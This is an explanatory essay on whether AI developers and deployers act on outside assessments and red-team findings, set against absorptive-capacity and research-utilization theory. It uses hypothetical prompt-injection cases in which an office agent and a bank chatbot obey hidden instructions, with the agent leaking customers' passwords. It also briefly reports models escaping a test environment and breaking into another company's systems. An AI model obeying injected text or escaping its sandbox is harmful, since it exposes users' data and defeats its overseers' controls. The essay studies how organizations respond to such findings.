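# Whether organizations act on outside AI risk assessments and red team findings

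## What it means to act on an outside assessment

An outside assessment of an AI system is an evaluation, audit, review or red team exercise by people who do not work for the organization being assessed. A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Most recipients of these assessments are developers, the companies that train AI models. Others are regulators, and some are deployers, which use AI systems in their products or decisions. The assessors report what is wrong or risky (findings) and often what the recipient should do about it (recommendations).

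An organization can receive an outside assessment without changing what it does. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes little consensus even on how developers should disclose outside results or act on them. One explanation for why only some organizations respond is absorptive capacity, the ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. This ability depends on what an organization's staff already know.

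### Who assesses AI systems, and in what form

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety assessment of the most capable ("frontier") models. Some work at small private organizations such as METR, which has roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which has 15 to 20 and concentrates on deception by AI models. Governments run larger teams. The UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has much less. Most assessors get only the access of an ordinary paying user.

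OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sorts the company's outside assessments into three forms. One is independent evaluation, in which an outside team applies its own methods to an early version of a model and draws its own conclusion about what the model can do. Such teams tested GPT-5 on long autonomous work, deception, planning laboratory experiments and offensive hacking, among other things. Some tested models with and without safety measures, and some could read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

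In a methodology review, outside reviewers examine the developer's own tests and evidence and recommend changes. This was done for gpt-oss, a model OpenAI released for anyone to download. Subject-expert probing is more like a structured trial. OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a "helpful-only" model, one trained to answer even harmful requests, and asked them to work through biological scenarios they invented. The specialists scored how much the model could help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

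OpenAI treats red teaming as separate from all three, as an exercise that stress-tests particular safeguards in detail. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, instead sorts outside assessments by purpose in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Outsiders may confirm the developer's work, test its conclusions by different methods (including red teaming), or supply expertise the developer lacks. The Forum adds that these assessments complement internal safety work rather than replace it.

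Each form of assessment gives the recipient something different to act on. A red team reports a vulnerability that someone can fix. A capability evaluation may produce a measurement but no recommendation, and the natural response is then a decision about release or safeguards. A developer could adopt every recommendation of a methodology review without changing the model.

Since early 2026 a few assessors have also worked inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses to monitor its own AI agents. In July and August METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The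 chief executives of both developers have since committed to hosting more such assessments. An Illinois law, SB 315, also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with its requirements.

### The terms of a commission

An assessment is commissioned if the recipient requested it, paid for it or provided access for it. Most of the deeper tests are commissioned, since only the developer can give outsiders access to an unreleased model.

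OpenAI's terms are the best documented. Its assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. The company offers all of them compensation, either money or free use of its models, though some decline it. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the results. In the contract excerpts it has made public, assessors may use their work for research and academic publication if they first submit it for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". The definition of confidential information includes the assessor's own work product. METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have all published reports after going through this review. OpenAI describes it as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause does not limit the grounds for refusing approval.

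An assessment described as "outside" may not be fully independent of the developer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites earlier research which found that many supposedly external audits were hybrids. The developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope, and in some cases could veto the publication of bad results. Brundage and colleagues worry that assessors who want access to the next model depend on the developer's goodwill, and so have a reason to soften a conclusion or leave it out. If that happens, the developer's response looks better than it should, because the report omits the finding that would have been hardest to act on.

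### A scale of responses

Uptake is the share of findings or recommendations that the recipient acts on. The figure means little without a definition of "acts on", because responses can range from no reply to a permanent rule.

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to sell an AI agent that does office work on a customer's computer. It hires a red team, which hides instructions in an ordinary text document and asks the agent to summarize it. In 14 of 50 attempts, the agent follows the hidden instructions and sends the customer's saved passwords to a stranger.

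| Response | What the developer does about the finding |
|---|---|
| No reply | Nobody answers the red team. The agent goes on sale on the planned date. |
| Written reply | A manager thanks the testers and argues that few customers keep passwords where the agent can reach them. |
| Corrected report | The developer rewrites the system card, the document it publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The claim that the agent ignores hidden instructions gives way to the figure of 14 in 50. The agent stays as it was. |
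| Remediation | Engineers fix this specific flaw. The testers repeat their 50 attempts, and every one fails. |
| Decision change | The developer postpones the release, or sells the agent without access to passwords. |
| Lasting change of policy | The developer adopts a rule: no agent gets access to passwords until outsiders have attacked it with hidden instructions. The rule covers later products, whose makers may never have seen the original report. |

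The order reflects how much the developer changes its conduct, not how well it has behaved. If the red team made a mistake, a written reply explaining the mistake is the right response. A corrected system card that leads customers to move their passwords may prevent more harm than fixing an obscure flaw.

Recipients also skip steps. A developer can postpone a release without ever repairing the fault, or repair it on the planned schedule without reconsidering anything. The gap between remediation and the two responses below it in the table is especially important because a fix can be very narrow. Engineers who stop the agent from obeying instructions in text documents may leave it open to the same trick in an image.

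### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

Researchers who study how officials use evaluations instead classify use by the part the report played in the recipient's thinking. Use is instrumental when a decision changes because of the report, conceptual when the report changes how people understand a problem, and symbolic when the recipient points to the report, or to the fact of having commissioned one, to support a position it holds for other reasons.

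Much of this goes back to Carol Weiss, whose 1979 paper *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, summarized on AcaWiki, set out seven meanings of "using" research. The one closest to instrumental use is the problem-solving model, in which officials commission a study to answer a question and then act on the answer. Weiss called this expectation "wildly optimistic". It requires someone with the authority to decide to face a well-defined decision that depends at least partly on information. Clear results must then arrive while that person is still deciding, and must not offend strong political interests. She thought studies occasionally affected decisions directly, but usually minor and narrow ones.

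Weiss thought conceptual use was more common. Ideas from research spread slowly among informed people and change how they understand the problem. Conaway, who has long worked to bring research and policy closer together, draws the same lesson from an earlier Weiss article, published in 1977, which found that officials use research more to understand a problem than to find its solution. An outside assessment that seems to have been ignored may therefore still have some influence. Weiss saw a danger in this, because wrong generalizations spread the same way as sound ones.

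Her tactical model is the nearest to symbolic use. An agency may fund research to deflect criticism, or ally itself with well-known researchers for the prestige. Martha Feldman and James March went further in a 1981 paper on information as signal and symbol. People in organizations "ask for reports and do not read them", as the blog Eight to Late quotes them in *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012). They also often act first and receive the information later. Feldman and March attributed this to how decision makers are judged, not to stupidity. Decision makers expect others to judge their choices in hindsight, so they have reason to gather more information than they can use. Above all, gathering information makes them look competent, and a thick file makes a choice seem legitimate whatever is in it. *Information seeking, use, and decision making* (Mishra, Allen and Pearman,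 2015) similarly reports that people often look for information after deciding, in order to justify the decision.

A response's place on the scale does not always show which of the three kinds of use occurred. If the developer of the office agent postpones its release because a supplier is late, but tells the press that it is heeding its red team, the delay would look like a decision change even though the use of the report was symbolic. If the developer instead rejects every recommendation, but its engineers start treating all documents as possible attacks after reading the report, the report has had a conceptual effect. That effect might not show until the next product, and it might never be traced back to the report.

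Landry and colleagues, in *The Ladder of Research Utilization*, pass on the criticism that conceptual and symbolic use are catch-all categories. Almost any report that led to no visible change could be said to have "informed thinking", and it is hard to see what evidence would refute that claim. Looking for acts that somebody can date and check is a better starting point, even though it misses some real influence.

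### Why uptake is hard to measure

Even when a developer visibly acts on a recommendation, it might have made the change anyway. Suppose an assessor makes 20 recommendations and a developer carries out 12, an uptake of 60 percent. If the developer's engineers had already planned nine of those 12, the assessment accounts for three changes, or 15 percent of what it recommended. The overlap could well be large where internal teams test for the same risks. Uptake can also understate an assessment's effect. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer expecting independent review may invest in better safeguards earlier. A count of recommendations would miss that effect because it comes before the assessor finds anything.

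Evidence that an organization acted on an outside assessment usually comes from the organization itself. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI states that testing by the American and British government institutes "led to concrete improvements in our systems". That may be true, but readers learn more from a list of recommendations with the developer's response to each, including those it rejected, and more still if the assessor repeats the test. Current guidance doesn't clearly encourage either practice. In its summary of *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI says assessments should disclose the system tested, its tools, the methods and resources, and the checks on the results, but doesn't list what the developer did afterwards.

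Easy recommendations inflate the uptake rate. A developer that accepts nine requests for clearer wording but refuses one to delay a release has a rate of 90 percent. If Weiss was right that direct effects fall mostly on minor decisions, we should expect a high rate even from an organization that never lets outsiders influence anything important. Assessors can also inflate the rate, knowingly or not, by recommending what they think the client will accept.

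Some outside assessments are never made public. Developers and assessors usually work under confidential contracts, which they negotiate case by case, and Brundage and colleagues found public reporting sparse and inconsistent. Google DeepMind, for instance, often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors, so nobody can ask them what happened to their findings. It is uncertain whether the public record overstates or understates how often developers act on findings. Companies have an obvious reason to approve publication of cases that ended in a fix, so the public cases probably make developers look more responsive than they are. But developers may also repair security flaws without disclosing them.

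Charnock and colleagues propose a partial remedy for assessments inside the companies. Assessors would publish detailed reports at least quarterly, listing the recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. The developer would publish its own account of which recommendations it plans to adopt, then report on its progress. Having both accounts would be much better than having one, but they would not show what the developer would have done without the assessment. To learn that, researchers need a comparison with similar organizations that received no assessment.

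## Why prior expertise limits what an organization can learn from outsiders

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in *Innovation and Learning* (1989) that a company must understand a discovery before it can use it, and that it gets much of that understanding from doing related research itself. Research and development (R&D) therefore produces new knowledge and also improves a company's ability to use other people's. They named this ability absorptive capacity. Economists had previously assumed that rivals could use a leaked discovery at almost no expense, and that every company therefore had less reason to do its own research. Cohen and Levinthal's next paper on the subject, *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), explains where the ability comes from. If they are right, the same outside assessment can be very useful to one recipient and useless to another.

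### The 1989 model

The idea fits in one equation:

z = M + γ(θΣMⱼ + T)

Here z is a company's technical knowledge, and M is the part it produces through its own research. Mⱼ is the research of another company, j, and Σ adds up the research of all the others. A share θ of that research, between 0 and 1, leaks out, for instance through publications or staff who change jobs. T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as from universities and government laboratories. Absorptive capacity, γ, is the fraction of the available outside knowledge that the company can use. It also lies between 0 and 1, and it rises with M, though by less and less as M grows.

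Since γ multiplies everything inside the brackets, outside knowledge is useless to a company that can't absorb any of it. A low θ and a low γ both reduce what a company learns from its rivals, but they need different remedies. The confidentiality contracts common in AI assessment lower θ because they keep findings from reaching other developers. Publishing the findings would raise θ, but it wouldn't help a company whose staff can't understand them.

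Suppose an assessor studies an AI model that drafts clinical notes, and sends the same report to the developer that trained the model and to a hospital that uses it. The report comes from outside the industry, so it belongs in T, and we can assume it contains 20 units of knowledge about the model's risks. We can also assume that γ equals M/(M + 10), a formula invented for this example. It starts at zero and approaches 1 as M grows, with each added unit of M raising it by less. The 10 represents the difficulty of the material.

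| Recipient | Own expertise (M) | Absorptive capacity (γ) | Gain from the report (γ × 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with a large safety team | 90 | 0.9 | 18 |
| Hospital with no AI safety staff | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same hospital after hiring a small team | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |

The hospital needs the report most because nobody there would otherwise discover the risks, but it gains nothing from the report without safety staff. Adding ten units of expertise would raise the hospital's gain from 0 to 10. Adding ten units to the developer's existing 90 would raise the developer's gain only from 18 to about 18.2.

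Some later models require the gain to be exactly zero. Bae (2016), in *R&D Spillovers with Endogenous Absorptive Capacity*, assumes that a firm that invests nothing in absorption gets nothing from its rivals' research, and criticizes an earlier model for letting knowledge arrive without such investment. The limit is weaker for knowledge that is easy to absorb. If the assessor writes "never let the model fill in drug doses", the doctors can act on it the same afternoon. Cohen and Levinthal allow that when outside knowledge takes no special expertise to use, a company's own research makes no difference to how much it absorbs.

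Knowledge is harder to absorb when it is complex, builds heavily on earlier findings, comes from a fast-moving field, or has not been written down explicitly. It is also harder to use if the people who produced it did not have the company's needs in mind, as is often true of university research. Most of these difficulties apply to AI safety research. But a commissioned assessment concerns the recipient's own system, so it should require less expertise to use than a general paper on the same risk.

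Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, object that the model's γ depends only on the company's own research and not on how much outside knowledge arrives. Under this assumption, the hospital's small team would absorb half of each report whether it received one or a hundred, but real staff would run out of time.

Leahy and Neary also object to Cohen and Levinthal's assumption that the harder the material, the more an extra unit of a company's own research adds to γ. They point out that this can't hold at the extreme, because no amount of research helps a company absorb what is impossible to absorb. In the example, the assumption fails well before that extreme. If the report is much harder, so that 90 replaces 10 in the formula, ten more units of expertise bring the developer an extra 0.5 units of knowledge instead of 0.2, which fits the assumption.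 But the hospital's first ten units of expertise bring it only 2 units of knowledge instead of 10, so harder material makes a first investment in expertise less rewarding for an organization starting from nothing.

The main implication holds despite these objections. Aghion and Jaravel emphasize in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* that outside knowledge and a company's own research complement each other. On this theory, a developer that shrank its safety team because outsiders now do the testing would also learn less from those outsiders.

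### Where absorptive capacity comes from

The 1990 paper begins with how individuals learn. People remember new information by linking it to concepts they already have, so those who know more about a subject also learn more about it. Cohen and Levinthal cite an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did, partly because they better understood what the programming concepts meant. People can also learn something in name only and fail to use it because they lack the context. For example, a hospital manager might accurately repeat an assessor's conclusion to the board without knowing which of the hospital's systems it affects. Brief exposure to the background doesn't help much, because learning that carries over to new problems takes sustained practice.

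Varied expertise helps as well as deep expertise. When nobody can tell which field the next useful finding will come from, a group with varied backgrounds is more likely to include someone who knows something related to it. A safety team made up entirely of machine learning engineers may be well prepared for a report on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) but badly prepared for one on how tired nurses use a chatbot.

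An organization's capacity to learn from outsiders depends on more than what its employees know individually, because the person who receives a report is rarely the person who can act on it. Many organizations rely on "gatekeepers", employees who follow outside work and translate it for their colleagues. But the colleagues need some background of their own to use the translation. Cohen and Levinthal also think a single gatekeeper works poorly when a field is changing quickly and it is unclear who inside the organization could use a piece of information, so it is better then to put many employees in contact with outsiders. Routing every outside report through one manager would therefore be riskier for a developer. Employees also need to know who else in the organization can help with a given problem.

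According to the paper, an organization can buy expertise only to a limited extent, whether by hiring staff, paying consultants or acquiring another company. This is because much of the necessary knowledge concerns the organization itself, including its routines and particular needs, and a lot of it is unwritten. Lee and Allen (1982) found considerable delays before new technical staff became integrated, especially in product and process development. A consultant could explain to the hospital what a high error rate means, but may not know that the night shift has stopped checking the model's notes.

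Some organizations never start building this capacity. Cohen and Levinthal call the extreme case "lockout", in which a company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never again be able to use new knowledge from it, however valuable. One cause is that the company can't recognize the signals that would change its mind about the field, so it sees no reason to invest and remains unable to recognize them. The other is that expertise builds on earlier expertise, so a late starter has to spend more to reach the same level and may reasonably decide against it even after noticing the opportunity. Cohen and Levinthal write that "the firm needs to have some absorptive capacity already to value it appropriately".

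The hospital could easily end up in this position, even if its managers are careful and open to outsiders. If nobody there can judge the report, the managers may see only an expensive document that changed nothing, and conclude that they need neither more reports nor anyone to read them. Cohen and Levinthal add that organizations with little expertise tend to look for alternatives only after a failure on some familiar measure, such as profit. With AI risks, the hospital might not look for alternatives until after an accident.

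### Understanding a report and using it

An organization may be good at understanding outside knowledge but bad at applying it. *Absorptive Capacity* (Zahra and George, 2002) therefore separates potential from realized capacity. Potential capacity is the ability to acquire outside knowledge and assimilate it (analyze and understand it). Realized capacity is the ability to transform that knowledge (combine it with what the organization already knows) and then exploit it. An AI developer has high potential and low realized capacity if its researchers discuss every red team report in detail but its product teams never hear about those discussions.

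Gergana Todorova and Boris Durisin objected to parts of this scheme in *Absorptive Capacity: Valuing a Reconceptualization* (2007). They wanted to restore a separate first step, recognizing the value of knowledge, because companies often fail there. Managers struggle to see the value of outside knowledge unrelated to what their main customers currently want. They may therefore undervalue safety findings if customers aren't asking about them.

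Todorova and Durisin also argued that transformation is an alternative to assimilation rather than a later step. An organization assimilates knowledge that fits its way of thinking, but has to change its way of thinking when the knowledge doesn't fit. The office agent, for example, obeyed instructions hidden in a text document. Engineers who regard this as a bug in how the agent opens text files can assimilate the finding and fix the bug. If the red team's point is that any text the agent reads can act as a command, the engineers have to rethink how the agent works. On this account, organizations will tend to absorb a narrow version of a broad finding, and a narrow fix may show that they have misunderstood it. Todorova and Durisin concluded that the distinction between potential and realized capacity no longer holds, because transformation is part of understanding knowledge, which leaves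 only exploitation as realized capacity. The simpler distinction between understanding an assessment and acting on it is probably enough to trace what happens to it.

Other researchers think the emphasis on prior knowledge leaves out too much about how organizations work. Volberda, Foss and Lyles (2009), in *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity*, reviewed nearly two decades of research and found that it had neglected causes such as organizational structure and reward systems. Two developers with equally expert safety teams could respond very differently to the same report if one promotes people for fixing what outsiders find and the other doesn't.

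### The match between assessor and recipient

So far γ has been a property of the recipient. Peter Lane and Michael Lubatkin argued in 1998 that it is a property of a pair, a "student" organization and a "teacher" organization, because a company may learn easily from one outsider and hardly at all from another. *Absorptive Capacity* (van den Bosch, van Wijk and Volberda, 2003) summarizes their argument that the student learns best when the two organizations share basic knowledge but have different specialties, have similar structures and pay policies, and have similar ideas about what the knowledge is for. Lane and Lubatkin used similar structures and pay policies as a sign that the organizations process knowledge in similar ways.

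Lane and Lubatkin tested this on research alliances between pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies. According to Volberda and colleagues, companies that had basic scientific knowledge in common with their partner reported learning more, and similarity matters more than R&D when knowledge passes between firms. Pharmaceutical companies enter such alliances to learn, so the result may not apply to an assessor whom the recipient merely tolerates. If it does, we should expect an AI developer to absorb a report from METR, whose staff build and test similar systems, more readily than one from a patients' group, even if the patients' group has found the more serious problem.

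Similarity helps only up to a point, because an outsider who knows exactly what the recipient knows has nothing to teach it. In *Optimal Cognitive Distance and Absorptive Capacity* (2007), Bart Nooteboom and colleagues describe learning as the product of how much two organizations know that is new to each other and how well they understand each other. As their ways of thinking grow further apart, the first increases and the second decreases, so learning should follow an upside-down U, with its peak at a moderate distance. They found this pattern in the innovation performance of companies in technology alliances.

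Economists see a similar tension in how countries grow. Aghion and Jaravel describe an "advantage of backwardness", in which a country far behind the technological frontier makes a larger advance each time one of its industries catches up. But the further behind a country is, the more skilled workers it needs to catch up, and skilled people tend to move to places that already have many of them. Whether these countries catch up or fall further behind depends on which effect is stronger.

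The 1989 equation treats all outside knowledge as new, but suppose the developer's safety team already knew 80 percent of what was in the report. Only 4 units would be new to it, and with a γ of 0.9 it would gain 3.6. The hospital with a small team knew none of the report, so it would still gain 10, and the hospital without a team would still gain nothing. An organization with modest expertise might therefore gain the most from an outside assessment, because it can follow the report but could not have written it. The developer may still show the higher uptake, since it can act quickly on findings it already had.

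Too much inward-looking expertise can also make an organization reject ideas from outside. Cohen and Levinthal warn that a group whose members share the same specialized language communicates well internally but may lose touch with outside sources, until it develops what managers call "not invented here" syndrome. They suggest this might explain why Katz and Allen (1982) found that members of project groups communicated less with outsiders the longer they had been in the group. Van den Bosch and colleagues cite a study of computer modem makers by Stock and colleagues (2001), which found that more intensive R&D was associated with better product development only up to a certain level. This is weak support for the idea at best, since R&D spending shows little about whether a company's staff listen to outsiders.

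### How well researchers have tested the theory

Cohen and Levinthal could not directly observe companies absorbing outside knowledge, so they tested one of its consequences. If companies do research partly to learn, they should do more of it where useful outside knowledge is plentiful but hard to absorb. The sample covered 1,719 business units of 318 American companies from 1975 to 1977. For each line of business, a separate survey had asked managers of R&D laboratories how relevant various sciences were to technical progress. Cohen and Levinthal assumed that basic sciences such as physics are harder to absorb than applied ones such as metallurgy, because researchers in basic science rarely have a company's needs in mind.

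The results largely matched the prediction. Companies spent more on R&D relative to sales where basic science was more relevant (estimated coefficient 0.189). For applied science the coefficient was −0.080, and the difference between the two was statistically significant. Computer science was an exception among the applied fields and looked more like a basic science, which the authors attributed to its rapid pace. The results support the theory only indirectly, because they explain how much companies spent on research and the data include no observations of a company using an outsider's idea.

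Later studies came closer to measuring the use of outside knowledge. Leahy and Neary list supporting evidence from industries in thirteen OECD countries, from individual firms and from pharmaceutical research. They single out Wakelin (1998), which used one data set to classify exporting companies as innovators or non-innovators and another to measure other firms' R&D. The innovators' exports responded more strongly to knowledge spilling over from that R&D. Using separate data sets makes it less likely that the result merely reflects how the study measured innovation.

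*The Capacity to Innovate* (Zou, Ertug and George, 2018), a meta-analysis of many such studies, found that absorptive capacity strongly predicted innovation and knowledge transfer, and was related to financial performance only through those two. Capacity increased with size among small companies but decreased with size among large ones, so a large headcount is not a good reason to credit an AI developer with expertise. Management support strengthened the link between capacity and innovation. The link was also stronger in studies that measured capacity with surveys than in those that used records such as R&D spending, possibly because managers who think well of their company rate it highly on both learning and innovation. If so, the survey studies overstate the effect.

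Measurement is the theory's weakest point. Lane, Koka and Pathak complained in 2006 that researchers had come to take absorptive capacity for granted and no longer stated the assumptions behind it, which Volberda and colleagues describe as having "devastating effects" on the validity of studies. More than 600 papers had used the concept by 2009. Some measured it by R&D spending, while one used a company's patents, new products and reputation. The theory is supposed to explain patents and new products, so a study that also uses them to measure capacity risks circular reasoning. Research on AI assessments could make a similar mistake by calling a developer "able to absorb findings" because it fixed what the red team reported, which would not explain why the developer fixed it. It is more useful to measure capacity before the developer responds, for example by counting the employees who already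 work on the risk or testing whether they can reproduce the flaw without the red team's help.

### When the knowledge is unwelcome

Researchers built this theory to explain innovation, where companies generally want what outsiders know. In the original definition, a company applies knowledge "to commercial ends", and in the 1989 model more knowledge always means more profit, so no company has a reason to avoid it. But acting on a risk finding can hurt sales. The office agent's developer may fully understand that the agent leaks passwords, and also that it would sell badly without access to them.

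Expertise might even reduce uptake of unwelcome findings, because the engineers best able to repair a flaw are also the best able to argue convincingly that it doesn't need repairing. Sometimes they will be right, which makes such refusals hard to judge from outside. Most of the theory on absorptive capacity concerns ability, although Volberda and colleagues cite work by Minbaeva and colleagues (2003) which holds that employees need both ability and motivation to absorb outside knowledge. The theory explains much less about why an organization would reject advice it understands, or about the difficulty of turning a clear finding into a change.

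### What the theory predicts about uptake

If a lack of prior expertise limits what organizations learn from outsiders, then organizations whose staff already work on a subject should act on a larger share of the findings they receive about it than organizations that receive similar findings but have no such staff. This difference should remain when the organizations are similar in size and wealth. If organizations without such staff act on just as large a share, a lack of expertise is not what limits them.

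The gap between expert and inexpert recipients should also depend on the finding. It should be small when the assessor names a specific flaw and supplies a tested fix, and large when the assessor argues that the recipient's whole method of evaluating a risk is unsound. If the gap were equally large in both cases, that would suggest that it comes from something else expert organizations have, perhaps money or a reputation to protect.

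Repeated assessments should do little for an organization that employs nobody who can learn from them. A company that is legally required to buy an audit every year but never hires anyone who works on the subject should respond about as poorly to the fifth audit as to the first. Steady improvement without such hiring would be evidence against lockout.

The theory also predicts that when a lack of expertise is the obstacle, organizations that fail to fix a problem will typically have misread the finding, sent it to the wrong team or fixed only a small part of the problem. If internal records show that staff described the risk accurately, knew of an affordable fix and still left the flaw in place, that would suggest the organization lacked motivation rather than expertise.

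## The cost of turning a finding into a change, and other reasons reports are set aside

Even expert staff have work to do before an outside finding changes anything. Someone has to put the finding into terms that the recipient's engineers use, work out which product it affects, and decide who pays for the repair. If this takes too much work, an organization that wanted to act on a report may leave it unused. Outsiders can't distinguish that organization from one that never intended to act.

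### Language, meaning and interests

In *A Pragmatic View of Knowledge and Boundaries* (2002), management researcher Paul Carlile studied why knowledge fails to pass between departments of a single company. He observed four departments that depended on each other to create and produce a high-volume product, and described what each knew as "localized, embedded, and invested" in its own work. People who have invested years in one way of working stand to lose something if a colleague's knowledge makes it obsolete.

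*Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (Carlile, 2004) distinguishes three boundaries between groups, each harder to cross than the one before. For example, all three could arise if a bank planned to launch a customer service chatbot and hired a red team to attack it.

At a syntactic boundary, the two groups lack a shared vocabulary. The red team reports "indirect prompt injection, 28 percent attack success rate". The bank's security staff rank every problem by how many customers it would affect, but the report doesn't include that number, so they don't know how to rank the finding. Once the two groups agree on a common scale, the testers only need to hand over their findings.

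At a semantic boundary, the groups use the same words but interpret them differently. The red team writes that the chatbot refuses 95 percent of requests for another customer's data. The testers mean this as a warning, but a product manager reads it as a good score. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once. Somebody has to explain what the refusal rate means for the bank, since sending the report again wouldn't help.

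At a pragmatic boundary, the groups understand each other but the change would hurt one of them. The red team recommends that the chatbot stop changing customers' account details. The team that built this feature would lose it, and the call center would need more staff. A clearer explanation won't settle this, so the bank has to negotiate a compromise, perhaps a code sent to the customer's phone before each change, and decide whose budget pays for it.

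Carlile (2004) argued in a working paper, *The Dynamics of Firm Knowledge and Competitive Advantage*, that companies get into trouble when they respond to a conflict of interests by merely passing information along. In his example, General Electric began in the early 1990s to sell passenger jet engines at cost and earn its money from servicing them, so it needed engines that were easy to service. It gave maintenance workers a way to propose design changes to its engineers. Its rival Pratt and Whitney also recognized that service mattered and bought service companies, but it did not change its engines or its organization to match. It made money only when it serviced General Electric's engines and usually lost money servicing its own.

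An AI developer could make a similar mistake by buying outside assessments without giving the assessors any influence over design. But Carlile chose the engine case to illustrate his framework, so it is weak evidence that the framework is right. The framework also does not show which obstacle is most common.

### Szulanski's study of practices that fail to spread

In *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, Szulanski (1996) tried to measure which obstacles matter most when one unit of a company copies a better practice from another. Eight companies, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox, identified 122 such transfers of 38 practices, such as software development procedures. Szulanski sent questionnaires to the unit that already had the practice, the unit adopting it and a third party, and received 271 replies. Respondents described how much trouble the transfer had caused, including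 delays, overspending and disappointment, and rated nine possible causes.

He analyzed the answers with canonical correlation, which weights the causes and the troubles so that the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible. The correlation was 0.87. A larger weight means the cause contributed more.

| Possible cause of trouble | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recipient lacks absorptive capacity | 0.53 |
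| Causal ambiguity (nobody can say exactly why the practice works or fails) | 0.34 |
| Arduous relationship (the units are distant and communicate with difficulty) | 0.33 |
| Recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| Company offers little support for transfers | 0.10 |
| Practice is unproven | 0.09 |
| Recipient doubts the source's reliability | 0.09 |
| Source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| Recipient is poor at making new practices routine | −0.25 |

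Szulanski concluded that lack of knowledge was a bigger cause of failed transfers than the jealousy, turf protection and resistance to change that managers usually blame. He also concluded that companies relying only on incentives were probably addressing the wrong problem.

His data don't fully support that conclusion. He selected companies that had strong incentives to spread good practices and were already trying to. If most recipients were fairly willing, differences in willingness could not explain much. He also had little access to transfers that companies had abandoned, where reluctance may have been strongest. The scale for absorptive capacity included questions about managerial competence and clear responsibilities, so a well-run unit could score highly without knowing much about the practice. Because many respondents skipped questions, the main analysis used only 87 of the 271 questionnaires.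 A second analysis with 142 produced the same top three causes, but the order of the smaller causes changed.

Absorptive capacity probably matters at least as much for an outside report. The recipients in Szulanski's study could visit a colleague who already used the practice successfully. A red team often has no working solution to show, so the recipient has to design one.

Causal ambiguity should carry over strongly to findings about how a model behaves, because engineers often can't say why a model refuses a request in one wording and accepts it in another. That makes narrow fixes more likely. Causal ambiguity should matter much less for a software bug that someone can trace to a line of code.

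The relationship between source and recipient may be an even bigger obstacle for outsiders, who work for a different employer and often leave when the contract ends. Longer stays inside a developer, like METR's three weeks at Anthropic, should make it easier to ask follow-up questions. Doubts about the source's reliability, which had little weight among colleagues, may matter more for outsiders, because colleagues can check each other's records more easily than a stranger's.

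The negative weight in the last row means that recipients who were better at making practices routine had more trouble. Szulanski hadn't expected this, and suggested that these recipients first had to unlearn their old routines. A developer with a well-established procedure for testing its models might likewise find it harder to accept that the procedure is unsound.

### What could happen to forty findings

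The difficulties of turning a finding into a change add up because the finding has to get through several stages, and failure at any one of them leaves the flaw in place. Suppose the red team gives the bank 40 findings, all correct. The numbers below are invented.

| Stage | Findings left | Why the others dropped out | What would help at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 40 | | |
| Understood | 34 | Staff could not tell what six findings meant for the chatbot. | A meeting in which the testers demonstrate each attack |
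| Reproduced | 26 | Staff could not get eight attacks to work. | The testers' exact prompts, settings and logs |
| Given an owner | 20 | The product and security teams each thought that six findings belonged to the other. | A manager with authority to assign every finding |
| Affordable before launch | 12 | Eight repairs would have delayed the launch or exceeded the budget. | Earlier testing, or permission to move the launch date |
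| Fixed | 10 | Two flaws were in the underlying model, which the bank cannot change. | A contract that obliges the model's developer to respond |
| Retested | 7 | Three fixes failed when the testers varied the attack. | Paid time for the testers to come back, and for engineers to try again |

Only 7 of the 40 findings, or 17.5 percent, end in a fix that works, although no stage eliminates more than eight. Even if 85 percent of findings survived each stage, only about 15 of the 40 would get through all six. The bank could truthfully announce that it had fixed 10 of the 12 findings it accepted for this release, an uptake of 83 percent.

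The most useful remedy is the one for the stage that loses the largest share of the findings that reach it. If staff understood all 40 findings and the later stages lost the same shares as before, the bank would have about 8 working fixes instead of 7. If it could afford every repair that had an owner, it would have nearly 12. Both estimates are probably optimistic, because a finding that staff couldn't understand without help will often be hard to reproduce too, and an expensive repair may be more likely to fail.

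Hiring safety engineers would help the bank understand and reproduce findings, and might make its fixes less narrow. It would do little about the six findings that nobody was responsible for or the eight that threatened the launch. So absorptive capacity is only part of the explanation, even in this example, where nobody at the bank is hostile to the red team.

### When the recipient understands the report and still doesn't act

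One rival explanation is distrust of outside ideas, or "not invented here." Katz and Allen (1980), in *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*, studied 50 project teams at one corporate research laboratory. On one randomly chosen day a week for 15 weeks, staff recorded whom they had talked to about work. Managers rated each team's performance from 1 to 7. Teams whose members had worked together for an average of 1.5 to 5 years scored 4.8 to 4.9, while those with five years or more scored 4.07. The decline in outside contact that Cohen and Levinthal cited was moderate (a correlation of −0.32 among teams with at least 2.5 years together).

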